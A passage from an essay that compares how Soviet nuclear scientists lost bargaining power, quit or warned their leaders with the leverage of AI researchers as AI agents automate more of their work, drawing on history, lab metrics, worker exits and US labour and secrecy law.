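The successful tests actually made the scientists easier to replace. Once a design has worked, a factory can copy it without new ideas from the designer. The 1949 test gave the state such a design for an atomic bomb, and the test of November 1955 gave it one for a hydrogen bomb of almost any size. But the state depended on the people who could run the plants for longer, because a design on paper was not enough to produce a bomb. Soviet intelligence had Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and it still took four years to build one. Problems with the first production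 reactor closed it for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

The project also trained successors quickly. Sakharov was 27 when he joined the hydrogen bomb work in 1948, and the state tested his "layer cake" design five years later. At that pace, the project might have replaced a leading designer in about five years, although few newcomers had Sakharov's ability.

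In 1955 the government founded a second weapons laboratory, in the Urals, which became known as Chelyabinsk-70. Its first staff came from Arzamas-16, including its scientific director, Kirill Shchelkin, who had been Khariton's deputy. The government wanted a reserve in case war destroyed Arzamas-16, and a competitor to push its scientists to work harder. The United States had set up its own second laboratory, at Livermore in California, three years earlier. Officials could now take a project to Chelyabinsk-70 if the scientists at Arzamas-16 were slow or reluctant. The rivalry also led to the duplicate test of 1962, which Sakharov tried to stop.

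Later history suggests that the programme no longer depended much on its founders. Kurchatov turned from weapons to controlled fusion after the 1955 test and died in 1960. Sakharov lost his access to secret work in 1968. Holloway puts the Soviet arsenal at roughly a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s, and at about 40,000 weapons by the mid-1980s.

Holloway dates the scientists' first serious moral doubts about the weapons to the hydrogen bomb test of November 1955. The government acquired a proven design and a second laboratory that same year, so the scientists' bargaining power was already falling by the time they had a reason to use it to restrain the state.

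### How much AI research does AI do?

AI laboratories already have close equivalents of the things that made Soviet physicists replaceable. A trained model is a working design that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run without its makers. Rival companies serve as second laboratories, as the Pentagon showed when it signed with OpenAI within days of breaking with Anthropic. AI models can also do part of the work of building the next model, so frontier AI researchers face a kind of substitute that the physicists never did.

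In November 2026, OpenAI published its latest measurements of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In October the agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a human researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed.

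Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of jobs writing complex code for running finished models. A laboratory would therefore cope much better with losing the people who monitor its training runs than with losing those who write that code.

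In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent activity for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But an agent can spend a whole day producing something useless, and as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and is little evidence of how many researchers they could replace.

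Using a different measure, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

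Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Beria could not tell how much he needed his physicists because he did not understand physics. Officials today may have the same difficulty with AI researchers because they lack the evidence, unless the companies show them more than they allow METR to publish.

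### Does leverage shrink as the models improve?

The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch has argued that AI employees' leverage over their companies shrinks as the models improve. A company listens to its researchers largely because it cannot build the next model without them, and each improvement in the models makes it a little less dependent on them. The journalist Garrison Lovely draws the same conclusion in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He adds that if AI research is among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, the people who build AI will lose their bargaining power before most other workers do, and he thinks they should use it while they have it.

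Lovely also reports that Google DeepMind staff in Britain who voted to unionize said they were considering "research strikes". They would hold back the work most likely to improve Google's main products but continue making minor updates so that nobody noticed. The tactic would work only if managers were as unable to judge research as Beria was and AI agents could not do the withheld work.

The first argument against Kirsch is that AI research still depends on human judgement. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data support this, since very little of what its agents produced was high-level planning. In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The researchers OpenAI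 interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

Academic scientists seem to work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. This suggests that AI increases demand for expert checking even as it takes over other work. But these were university scientists using a chatbot, so the finding may not apply to AI laboratories with teams of agents.

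Human judgement may not remain scarce for long. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer still suggests that respondents valued the agents highly relative to people in their own profession.

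Researchers may also stay valuable because of their tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and never fully write down. The need for such knowledge helps explain why the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb that Fuchs had already described. Training a frontier model also takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize early that a run is going wrong. But OpenAI's experience suggests that agents can learn some of it. Staff there report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

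Competition for talent is the most visible sign that researchers still matter. Lovely mentions pay packages worth billions of dollars, which no company would offer to someone it could easily replace. But high pay partly reflects companies' fear of losing researchers to rivals, so it is weaker evidence of how much researchers would matter to a single state project with no domestic rivals. The Chinese government's caution about taking over its laboratories suggests that the fear of losing talent can restrain a state too, at least while researchers have somewhere else to go.

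Individual researchers are in a weaker position than the profession as a whole. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that perhaps no employee could stop the release of a risky model alone, and that when people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others take their places, often with similar ideas. It argues that organizing is more promising. A group that leaves together is harder to replace, but how much harder depends on the extent to which AI substitutes for human work or complements it.

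### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real laboratory's losses. Suppose AI does a share *a* of a laboratory's research, people do the rest, and a share *s* of the staff leaves. If AI work and human work add up, the laboratory loses only what the people who left were producing, so output falls by (1 − *a*)*s*. If no research can be finished without human work, output falls in proportion to the number of staff, by *s*, however much AI does. The table shows both cases when 30% of the staff leave.

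| | AI does 20% of the research | AI does 80% of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if AI and human work add up | 24% | 6% |
| Extra AI work needed to make up that loss | 120% more | 7.5% more |
| Fall in output if nothing finishes without human work | 30% | 30% |

Under the first assumption, Kirsch is right, and the effect is even stronger than the fall in output suggests. To replace the people who left, the laboratory would have to more than double its use of agents if AI does a fifth of the research, but increase it only slightly if AI does four-fifths. Under the second assumption, automation does not reduce the researchers' leverage, because no number of extra agents can make up for losing them.

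Current evidence favours the second assumption for whole research projects, and the first for a growing number of the tasks within them. Agents still fail, or need help, on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, and people still decide what to work on and what to do with the results. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. Liao and colleagues likewise argue that speeding up some tasks in science may achieve little if other essential ones stay slow.

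However, the 30% figure in the table's last row is probably too high even now, because it holds only if the remaining staff have no time to spare for the essential work. If only half of the staff's time went on steps that agents could not do, the 70% who stayed could cover those steps by giving agents the rest. The work would still need humans, but it could continue without the people who left. The loss would be much worse if the leavers included the few people whose judgement everyone else relied on, so a walkout by a few senior researchers could matter more than one by many juniors.

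No frontier laboratory has lost a third of its researchers while using agents as good as today's, so nobody has tested either assumption directly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year, but it was studying a company with its staff in place. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher by March 2028, the first assumption will become much more realistic. Researchers who are waiting for a better moment to use their leverage may then find that they have missed the best one, as the Soviet physicists found after 1955.

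## Could scientists refuse or leave, and did it change anything?

Being hard to replace gives scientists leverage only if they can stop working. Soviet weapons scientists sometimes could, even under Stalin, although few did so by openly refusing. The table compares four who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected, worked on biological weapons. No leading Soviet nuclear bomb designer is known to have defected.

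| Scientist | How he left | Cost to him | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Asked twice to leave the atomic project in autumn 1945; Stalin let him go in December | Lost his institute for more than eight years | No sign of delay |
| Lev Landau | Stopped weapons work after Stalin's death in 1953 and refused to return in 1955 | Never travelled abroad again, partly because of his politics | None visible |
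| Yakov Zeldovich | Moved to astrophysics in the 1960s | Little, apart from limits on travel | None visible |
| Vladimir Pasechnik | Defected to Britain in October 1989 | Gave up his country and his post | Exposed it, which led to inspections and helped bring about an official ban |

### Declining to join

Sakharov turned down the atomic project twice before he worked on a bomb. In *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov*, Gorelik (2002) links the refusals to Sakharov's excitement about pure physics. He seems to have suffered no harm for refusing, but the refusals only delayed his entry into weapons work. In 1948 the government assigned him to a group studying the hydrogen bomb under his teacher, Igor Tamm.

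Boris Ioffe, then a student at Moscow University, had less choice. In 1947 the dean's office moved him and some friends from theoretical physics to a department called "The Structure of Matter", a cover name for nuclear physics. Ioffe recalls in *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's* that they argued with the dean for a month and then gave in. He later thought the transfer had made his career. In spring 1950 an order came from the very top, perhaps from Beria or Stalin, for his institute to design a reactor within weeks to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs. The institute put all its theorists on the job.

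Scientists could decline an invitation more easily than an order. Either way, the state could ask someone else or come back later.

### Kapitsa's resignation

Holloway, who reviewed Kapitsa's letters for The New York Review of Books in 1990, concluded that Kapitsa objected to Beria's heavy-handed management and to copying the Americans, but not to a Soviet bomb itself. The letters, published in Moscow in 1989, do not support the belief, held by many people in the West, that he had refused on moral grounds to build one.

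On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that the state would sooner or later have to give scientists the standing that patriarchs of the church had once had beside the emperor. Since it was not ready to, he asked to leave the project. Stalin did not reply. Kapitsa tried again on 25 November, in the letter where he compared Beria to a conductor who could not read the score. He wanted the project to concentrate on one cheaper, faster route to the bomb and administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature. He complained that he felt responsible for everything, "and yet I have no power to do things my way."

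That complaint casts doubt on whether Kapitsa wanted to leave. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that the threat to resign may have been rhetorical, and that Kapitsa's main message was that he could run the project better himself. He seems to have aimed some of his criticism at Kurchatov as well as Beria. Kapitsa's son told PBS that his father and Beria were rivals. If the threat was rhetorical, Kapitsa was using it to gain influence. This works only when the other side would rather change course than lose the person, but Stalin kept Beria and let Kapitsa go.

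The government punished Kapitsa later, and for a different official reason. He still ran his institute and a government agency for producing oxygen. In April 1946 Stalin sent him a friendly note that mentioned a possible meeting. In Holloway's account, the note alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin refused, but promised to remove Kapitsa. A state commission had found only slight defects in Kapitsa's latest oxygen equipment, but the government now ordered a wider review and added three engineers he considered opponents. The new report was much harsher, and on 17 August the government dismissed him from both the agency and the institute.

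Kapitsa retreated to his country house and set up a small laboratory there. He later lost his last teaching post at Moscow University, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. He was still willing to do military work, and in these years he studied the use of energy beams against aircraft and missiles and tried to interest the country's leaders in the idea. He got his institute back in January 1955.

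Nothing suggests that Kapitsa's departure slowed the bomb. Kurchatov kept pursuing several routes at once, and the first bomb followed the American design that Kapitsa had not wanted to copy. His dismissal may even have helped, because his institute, under a new director, did important calculations for both the atomic and hydrogen bombs.

Refusing became safer after Stalin. In Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Khrushchev recalls asking Kapitsa why he would not work on defence. Kapitsa answered that scientists, like artists, wanted other people to talk about their work. He was again objecting to the conditions of weapons work rather than to the weapons, but this time he kept his institute.

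### Landau did less, then stopped

Landau despised the Soviet state but did calculations for its bombs. In 1952 he decided to do as little secret work as possible, and said that anyone withdrawing from such projects should do so very carefully. In January 1953, at the height of an antisemitic campaign, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish, and that secret work gave him "some influence".

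These remarks come from a KGB report of December 1957, which draws on informers and listening devices. Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) gives the report in an unverified translation, so the exact wording is uncertain. But a colleague also remembered Landau saying after Stalin's death that he was no longer afraid and would not do this work again. In late March 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, called Landau in to discuss new secret projects. Landau politely talked his way out of them, agreeing to occasional consultations, and then told an informer there would be none.

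Even Landau's reluctant work was very valuable. The state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for his part in the hydrogen bomb, and an archival study, *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), confirms that he contributed a great deal to the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. His group did the calculations for the "layer cake" hydrogen bomb design by hand, a kind of problem the Americans put off until they had computers. It had to invent a new method of calculation and keep small errors from growing until they swamped the answer.

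A second group of mathematicians, under Andrei Tikhonov, worked on the same calculations as a backup. At first they denied that the error problem existed. The general in charge settled the dispute by ordering them to adopt the method of Landau's group, according to a passage from a Sakharov biography quoted in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019). By the time Landau stopped, other people already knew how to do what he had done.

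Landau suffered much less for leaving than Kapitsa did. He kept his post and his seminar, and the KGB left him at liberty despite a file full of remarks about Soviet fascism. He had hoped that giving up secret work would help him travel abroad, but he never got permission. His friend Evgeny Lifshitz thought the authorities were afraid that he would defect.

### Zeldovich's change of subject

Other leading theorists left without objecting to anything. Tamm and the mathematician Nikolai Bogoliubov returned to Moscow in autumn 1953, once the layer cake was finished. A younger colleague of Bogoliubov's stayed. He recalls in *Remembering Nikolai Nikolaevich Bogoliubov* (2009) that Bogoliubov "handed" him to another team, where he spent three years on an atomic artillery shell.

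Zeldovich followed a similar path a decade later. He had worked on particle theory alongside his weapons work since 1950, and by the 1960s he had been named a Hero of Socialist Labour three times. The American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility* describes him, Sakharov and David Frank-Kamenetskii as turning to pure science after completing their main weapons task. Frank-Kamenetskii moved into astrophysics first, and Zeldovich soon followed. Zeldovich became one of the leading cosmologists of his time, although the state did not let him travel to the West until the 1980s.

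Zeldovich's departure was more a change of career than a refusal, and it put no pressure on the government. He asked for nothing, and he left after solving the problems the state had most needed him for. Kosyakov (2023), in *A farewell to particles*, describes making a similar move later. He designed weapons at Sarov for about 20 years, then turned to particle theory in 1991 and stayed at the same institute. In his view, weapons physics had by then run out of new ideas worth testing. When work becomes routine, the most original people want to leave, and their employer has less reason to stop them.

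### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. The network secretly developed biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning them. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, Pasechnik contacted the British, who took him to London. He told them that the programme was far larger than Western intelligence had believed and that it included work on plague that antibiotics could not treat. David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

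Western governments had suspected a secret programme for years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Pasechnik could name institutes and describe what they did.

In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow, and their governments then raised the matter with Gorbachev. In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid or denied much of the work. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and banned it that April. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States later that year and supported much of Pasechnik's account.

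Pasechnik was only partly responsible for the ban. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Yeltsin wanted Western help. But without Pasechnik, the protests and inspections would almost certainly not have happened when they did. Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

### Quiet exits and exits with information

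Among these four cases, the quiet departures changed little, but Pasechnik took information abroad, and his departure helped to change policy. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and his differs from the others in several other ways.

There is fairly good evidence that quiet exits did not cause major delays. Landau, Tamm and Bogoliubov had all stopped weapons work by the end of 1953 or soon after, and the Soviet Union still successfully tested its much more powerful two-stage design in November 1955. The exits may have caused small delays that nobody recorded.

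However, revealing secret information was not enough by itself to bring about change. The KGB report says that in May 1957 Landau told Victor Weisskopf, a visiting American physicist, that Tamm had done calculations for atomic and hydrogen bombs. This was a serious breach of secrecy, but it gave foreign governments nothing to act on, because they already knew that the Soviet Union had such bombs and no treaty forbade them. Pasechnik, by contrast, revealed that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty, at a time when its leader wanted good relations with the West.

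No comparable treaty bans the development of powerful AI. A researcher who left a secret American AI project could reveal that it was dangerous, but other governments might respond by speeding up their own. The information would be more useful if it showed that the government was breaking a law or a public promise.

One person's exit can also make it harder for others to leave. The physicist George Gamow attended a conference in Brussels in 1933 and did not return to the Soviet Union. When Kapitsa, who had been working in Cambridge for thirteen years, visited the Soviet Union in 1934, officials refused to let him go back to England. Kozhevnikov thinks they may have had Gamow in mind.

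### What have exits from AI companies achieved?

The largest threat by AI employees to quit succeeded within five days. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the board left.

The OpenAI employees' threat to quit was credible because nearly all of them joined in and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The board had no other workforce, and losing nine-tenths of the staff would have left little of the company. Employees also had a financial interest in the company's survival, because a planned sale of their shares depended on it. They used their leverage to decide who ran OpenAI and made no demands about how it built or tested its models. Under a single state project, researchers would have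 no rival employer to join, and automation could make a walkout easier for the project to survive.

In 2018 a smaller exit at Google had a more direct effect on military work. Several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. After the protest, Google decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the pledge in 2025.

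Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI in 2024 came closer to Pasechnik's, although the stakes were much lower. Kokotajlo, a researcher on the governance team, left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million for refusing. After Vox reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' shares and released most of those employees from the promise. Kokotajlo's exit helped change this policy because it exposed something that OpenAI found hard to defend, but it did not change how OpenAI developed its models.

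The resignations of 2026 have mostly involved one person at a time. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, quit over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected to possible surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal weapons acting without human authorization. A few days earlier, OpenAI had revised the agreement's wording on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. The agreement stayed in place after she left.

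In September another researcher left Anthropic over safety, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Such statements may influence voters, politicians or future employees, but there is no public evidence that any of these three departures stopped a release or ended a contract. Unlike Landau and Zeldovich, these researchers explained publicly why they left, which Soviet scientists could not safely do. Yet each company could replace one person, and the public already knew that many AI researchers were worried.

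A larger revolt might get a harsher response. The Cairo Review predicts that if employees rebelled against defence work, American officials would use legal powers, procurement pressure or classification. A walkout that forced a company to drop a military project could therefore prompt the government to take more control of the company.

### Can the government make researchers work?

American law gives the government far more power to compel a company than to compel an individual researcher. The Defense Production Act lets the president require "any person" capable of performing a contract for national defence to accept it and put it ahead of other business. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. "Person" includes companies, but the act excludes "contracts of employment". The president could not use it to make an Anthropic engineer stay in the job, but could order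 Anthropic to supply Claude, although how far the act reaches is unsettled.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, gives researchers further protection. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) and *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down state laws that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allows a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, but the act expressly does not require any individual to work without consent.

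The Thirteenth Amendment does not prevent a military draft, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1918. In 1950 Congress passed a law to draft doctors and dentists for the Korean War. The government would now need a new act of Congress to draft anyone, so a draft of AI researchers is a remote possibility. In June 2025 four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer and its former head of research, volunteered as US Army reserve officers. The army can order reserve officers to active duty, and they cannot simply resign as they could from a company.

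Full nationalization would weaken researchers' collective power much more than their individual right to quit. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did so in 1981. Researchers in a government laboratory could still resign, but those who organized a walkout to change a policy could lose their jobs and perhaps face prosecution.

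A state that gives a company an order depends on the company's staff to carry it out. If officials ordered an AI company to train a model for a use its staff opposed, and enough of them resigned, the company might be unable to comply. The state could not force them to return, so it would have to persuade them, hire others or make do with AI agents.

### How secrecy and borders restrict exit

Frontier AI researchers in the United States can usually leave one company for a rival almost at once, especially in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Classification would make moving much harder, because a researcher who left a classified project would need another cleared employer to continue the same work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and courts rarely second-guess decisions to refuse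 or withdraw one.

The duty of secrecy would outlast the job, because people who receive access to classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life. Some must also submit their writing to the government before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from the book, although the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it contained no classified information. An AI researcher could leave a secret project but might be unable to explain why, and the exit would then resemble Landau's more than Kokotajlo's.

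Foreign researchers would have the least freedom. The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so classifying a laboratory's work would force many of its staff out. Export rules can have a similar effect without classification. They treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person has permanent residence or another exemption. If the government put frontier training methods under these rules, a company might need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer read a colleague's code.

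This would affect a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many foreign researchers also depend on their employer for permission to stay. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Resigning on principle can therefore mean moving a family abroad, while a citizen with savings can take a year off.

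Some Chinese AI researchers reportedly face informal limits on going abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the authorities feared that travelers would reveal secrets. The Information reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban. If such limits spread, Chinese researchers would lose some of the leverage they get from being able to leave.

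Closing the border can also damage the work a state wants to protect. After the Soviet authorities barred Kapitsa from leaving in 1934, they built him an institute and bought his equipment from Cambridge, but he could not resume his research until the autumn of 1936. AI researchers need less specialized equipment and could probably return to work sooner, but a government that prevents them from leaving cannot be sure of getting their best ideas.

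## Did internal warnings change Soviet decisions?

Most Soviet weapons scientists who had doubts about nuclear tests or nuclear war stayed in the programme and raised their doubts privately. Records are good enough to judge the effect of six internal warnings made between 1954 and 1967. One, a 1963 suggestion for a partial ban on nuclear tests, probably helped change a decision. The other five had no visible effect at the time.

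As in the earlier Soviet cases, the main test is whether the leaders would probably have made the same decision without the scientists. The evidence is uneven. The 1954 paper and the 1967 letter survive as documents, but the accounts of 1958, 1961 and 1962 rely heavily on Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990) and so give mainly his side of each conversation.

### The 1954 paper on the danger to life

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Kurchatov and three other senior scientists in the Soviet project then drafted an article on the danger of atomic war. PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in the U.S.S.R* quotes their warning that exploding "around 100 hydrogen bombs" could make life on earth impossible. Later research suggests this figure was far too low, but the scientists who knew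 most about the weapons were alarmed.

The scientists wanted to publish the article, which was partly a reply to President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 that countries hand over some of their nuclear material for peaceful use. The scientists argued that this would leave the danger in place, and that only a complete ban on nuclear weapons would remove it. Such a ban was already official Soviet policy. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister then in charge of nuclear weapons, sent the draft to the party leadership on 1 April, but it never appeared in the press.

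A well-known speech by Malenkov is not good evidence of the paper's influence, because he gave it on 12 March, almost three weeks before Malyshev sent the draft. Malenkov's warning that a new world war would mean the destruction of world civilization closely resembles the scientists' argument, and Kurchatov or Malyshev could have briefed him earlier. But the idea was already public, since Eisenhower had spoken in his December speech of the probability of "civilization destroyed".

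Soviet policy then moved away from the scientists' view. Party doctrine held that a world war would destroy only capitalism, and Malenkov's rivals, including Khrushchev, objected to his speech. Malenkov returned to the doctrine on 26 April, less than four weeks after the paper reached the leadership. In 1956 Khrushchev himself told a party congress that war was no longer inevitable. The paper may have helped persuade him, but by then the Soviet Union also had a tested two-stage hydrogen bomb to deter an attack.

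### Kurchatov's plea in 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries kept testing, and by September Khrushchev had decided to resume. Sakharov met Kurchatov and argued against the new tests. Kurchatov agreed and flew to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, to ask him to cancel them.

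No Soviet scientist was better placed than Kurchatov to ask Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev had let him visit British laboratories by himself in 1956, and wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by PBS, that such a man deserved "our complete trust and respect". Khrushchev still refused, and testing resumed on 30 September. According to Sakharov, the request displeased Khrushchev and damaged Kurchatov's standing with him.

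All three nuclear powers stopped testing that November, but Kurchatov's plea is unlikely to be the reason. In August, before his trip, the United States and Britain had offered to suspend their tests for a year from 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out one more round of tests, which Khrushchev seems to have wanted before the pause, and stopped a few days after that date.

### Sakharov's appeals in 1961 and 1962

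Sakharov opposed atmospheric tests mainly because of their effect on health. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) explains that a hydrogen bomb releases enormous numbers of neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Carbon-14 lasts for thousands of years and enters every living thing. In 1957 Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded would cause about 10,000 casualties. He assumed that no dose is completely safe, so a tiny risk to each person would add up to many victims across the world's population over many generations, although nobody could identify them.

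The government let Sakharov publish this work in 1958, when Soviet diplomats were campaigning against American tests and American officials were promoting "clean" bombs that would produce less fallout. Sakharov's figures helped the Soviet campaign because even a clean bomb produces carbon-14. The government was much less receptive when he used them to argue against Soviet tests.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of officials and weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume testing that autumn. During the meeting, Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would benefit the Americans more and would endanger the talks on a test ban and disarmament. Khrushchev answered at the dinner afterwards, in a long speech in front of Sakharov's colleagues. In Sakharov's account, Khrushchev said "Leave politics to us" and that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people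 like Sakharov. He also justified the tests as a way to show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union.

The tests began on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history, which Sakharov had helped to design. His 1957 figure implies about 500,000 casualties from that explosion. Sakharov and his colleagues had reduced the fallout by replacing some of the uranium with lead, which also halved the yield, but they could not persuade Khrushchev to cancel the test.

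After Khrushchev's humiliating rebuke, Sakharov kept his post and his access to secret work, and in 1962 he received his third Hero of Socialist Labour award.

In September 1962 Sakharov made a much smaller request, asking the government to cancel one test. Arzamas-16 and the second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had each designed a powerful bomb, and the designs were so similar that he thought testing both was pointless. The programme would have lost very little by cancelling one, and by his estimate it would have spared a great many people.

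Efim Slavsky, the minister who ran the nuclear weapons programme, refused to stop the test. Sakharov then telephoned Khrushchev in Turkmenistan. Khrushchev said he would ask Frol Kozlov, a senior party official, to look into it, but Kozlov did not stop the test. Sakharov recalled putting his head down on his desk and weeping when he learned it had gone ahead. Khrushchev's memoirs also describe Sakharov pleading with him by telephone not to test, which supports the general story, though not every detail.

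Sakharov's failure in 1962 is in some ways more informative than Khrushchev's rebuke of him in 1961. Khrushchev could say that resuming tests was a political decision, but whether the country needed two tests of almost the same design was largely a technical question, and Sakharov was one of the best people in the world to answer it. The minister's wishes and the second laboratory's interest in testing its own bomb still outweighed his advice.

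### The 1963 suggestion of a partial test ban

In 1963 Viktor Adamsky, a theorist who worked with Sakharov at Arzamas-16, proposed banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. This would avoid the main obstacle to a test ban, which was disagreement over inspections. American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil because distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, but Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. Other countries could detect the tests Adamsky proposed banning much more easily.

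Adamsky drafted a letter to Khrushchev, and Sakharov took the proposal to Slavsky in Moscow. Slavsky had blocked Sakharov over the duplicate test, but he liked this idea and passed it on. Sakharov recalled that Slavsky later told him the leadership was very interested. Khrushchev publicly proposed such a ban on 2 July, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

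The idea itself was not new, and Khrushchev had already turned down Western versions of it:

- In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere.
- In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate end to atmospheric tests.
- In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward a draft treaty that left out underground tests.

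Khrushchev also had new reasons to accept. Von Hippel notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had sobered both sides. Both had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and wanted better relations with the West.

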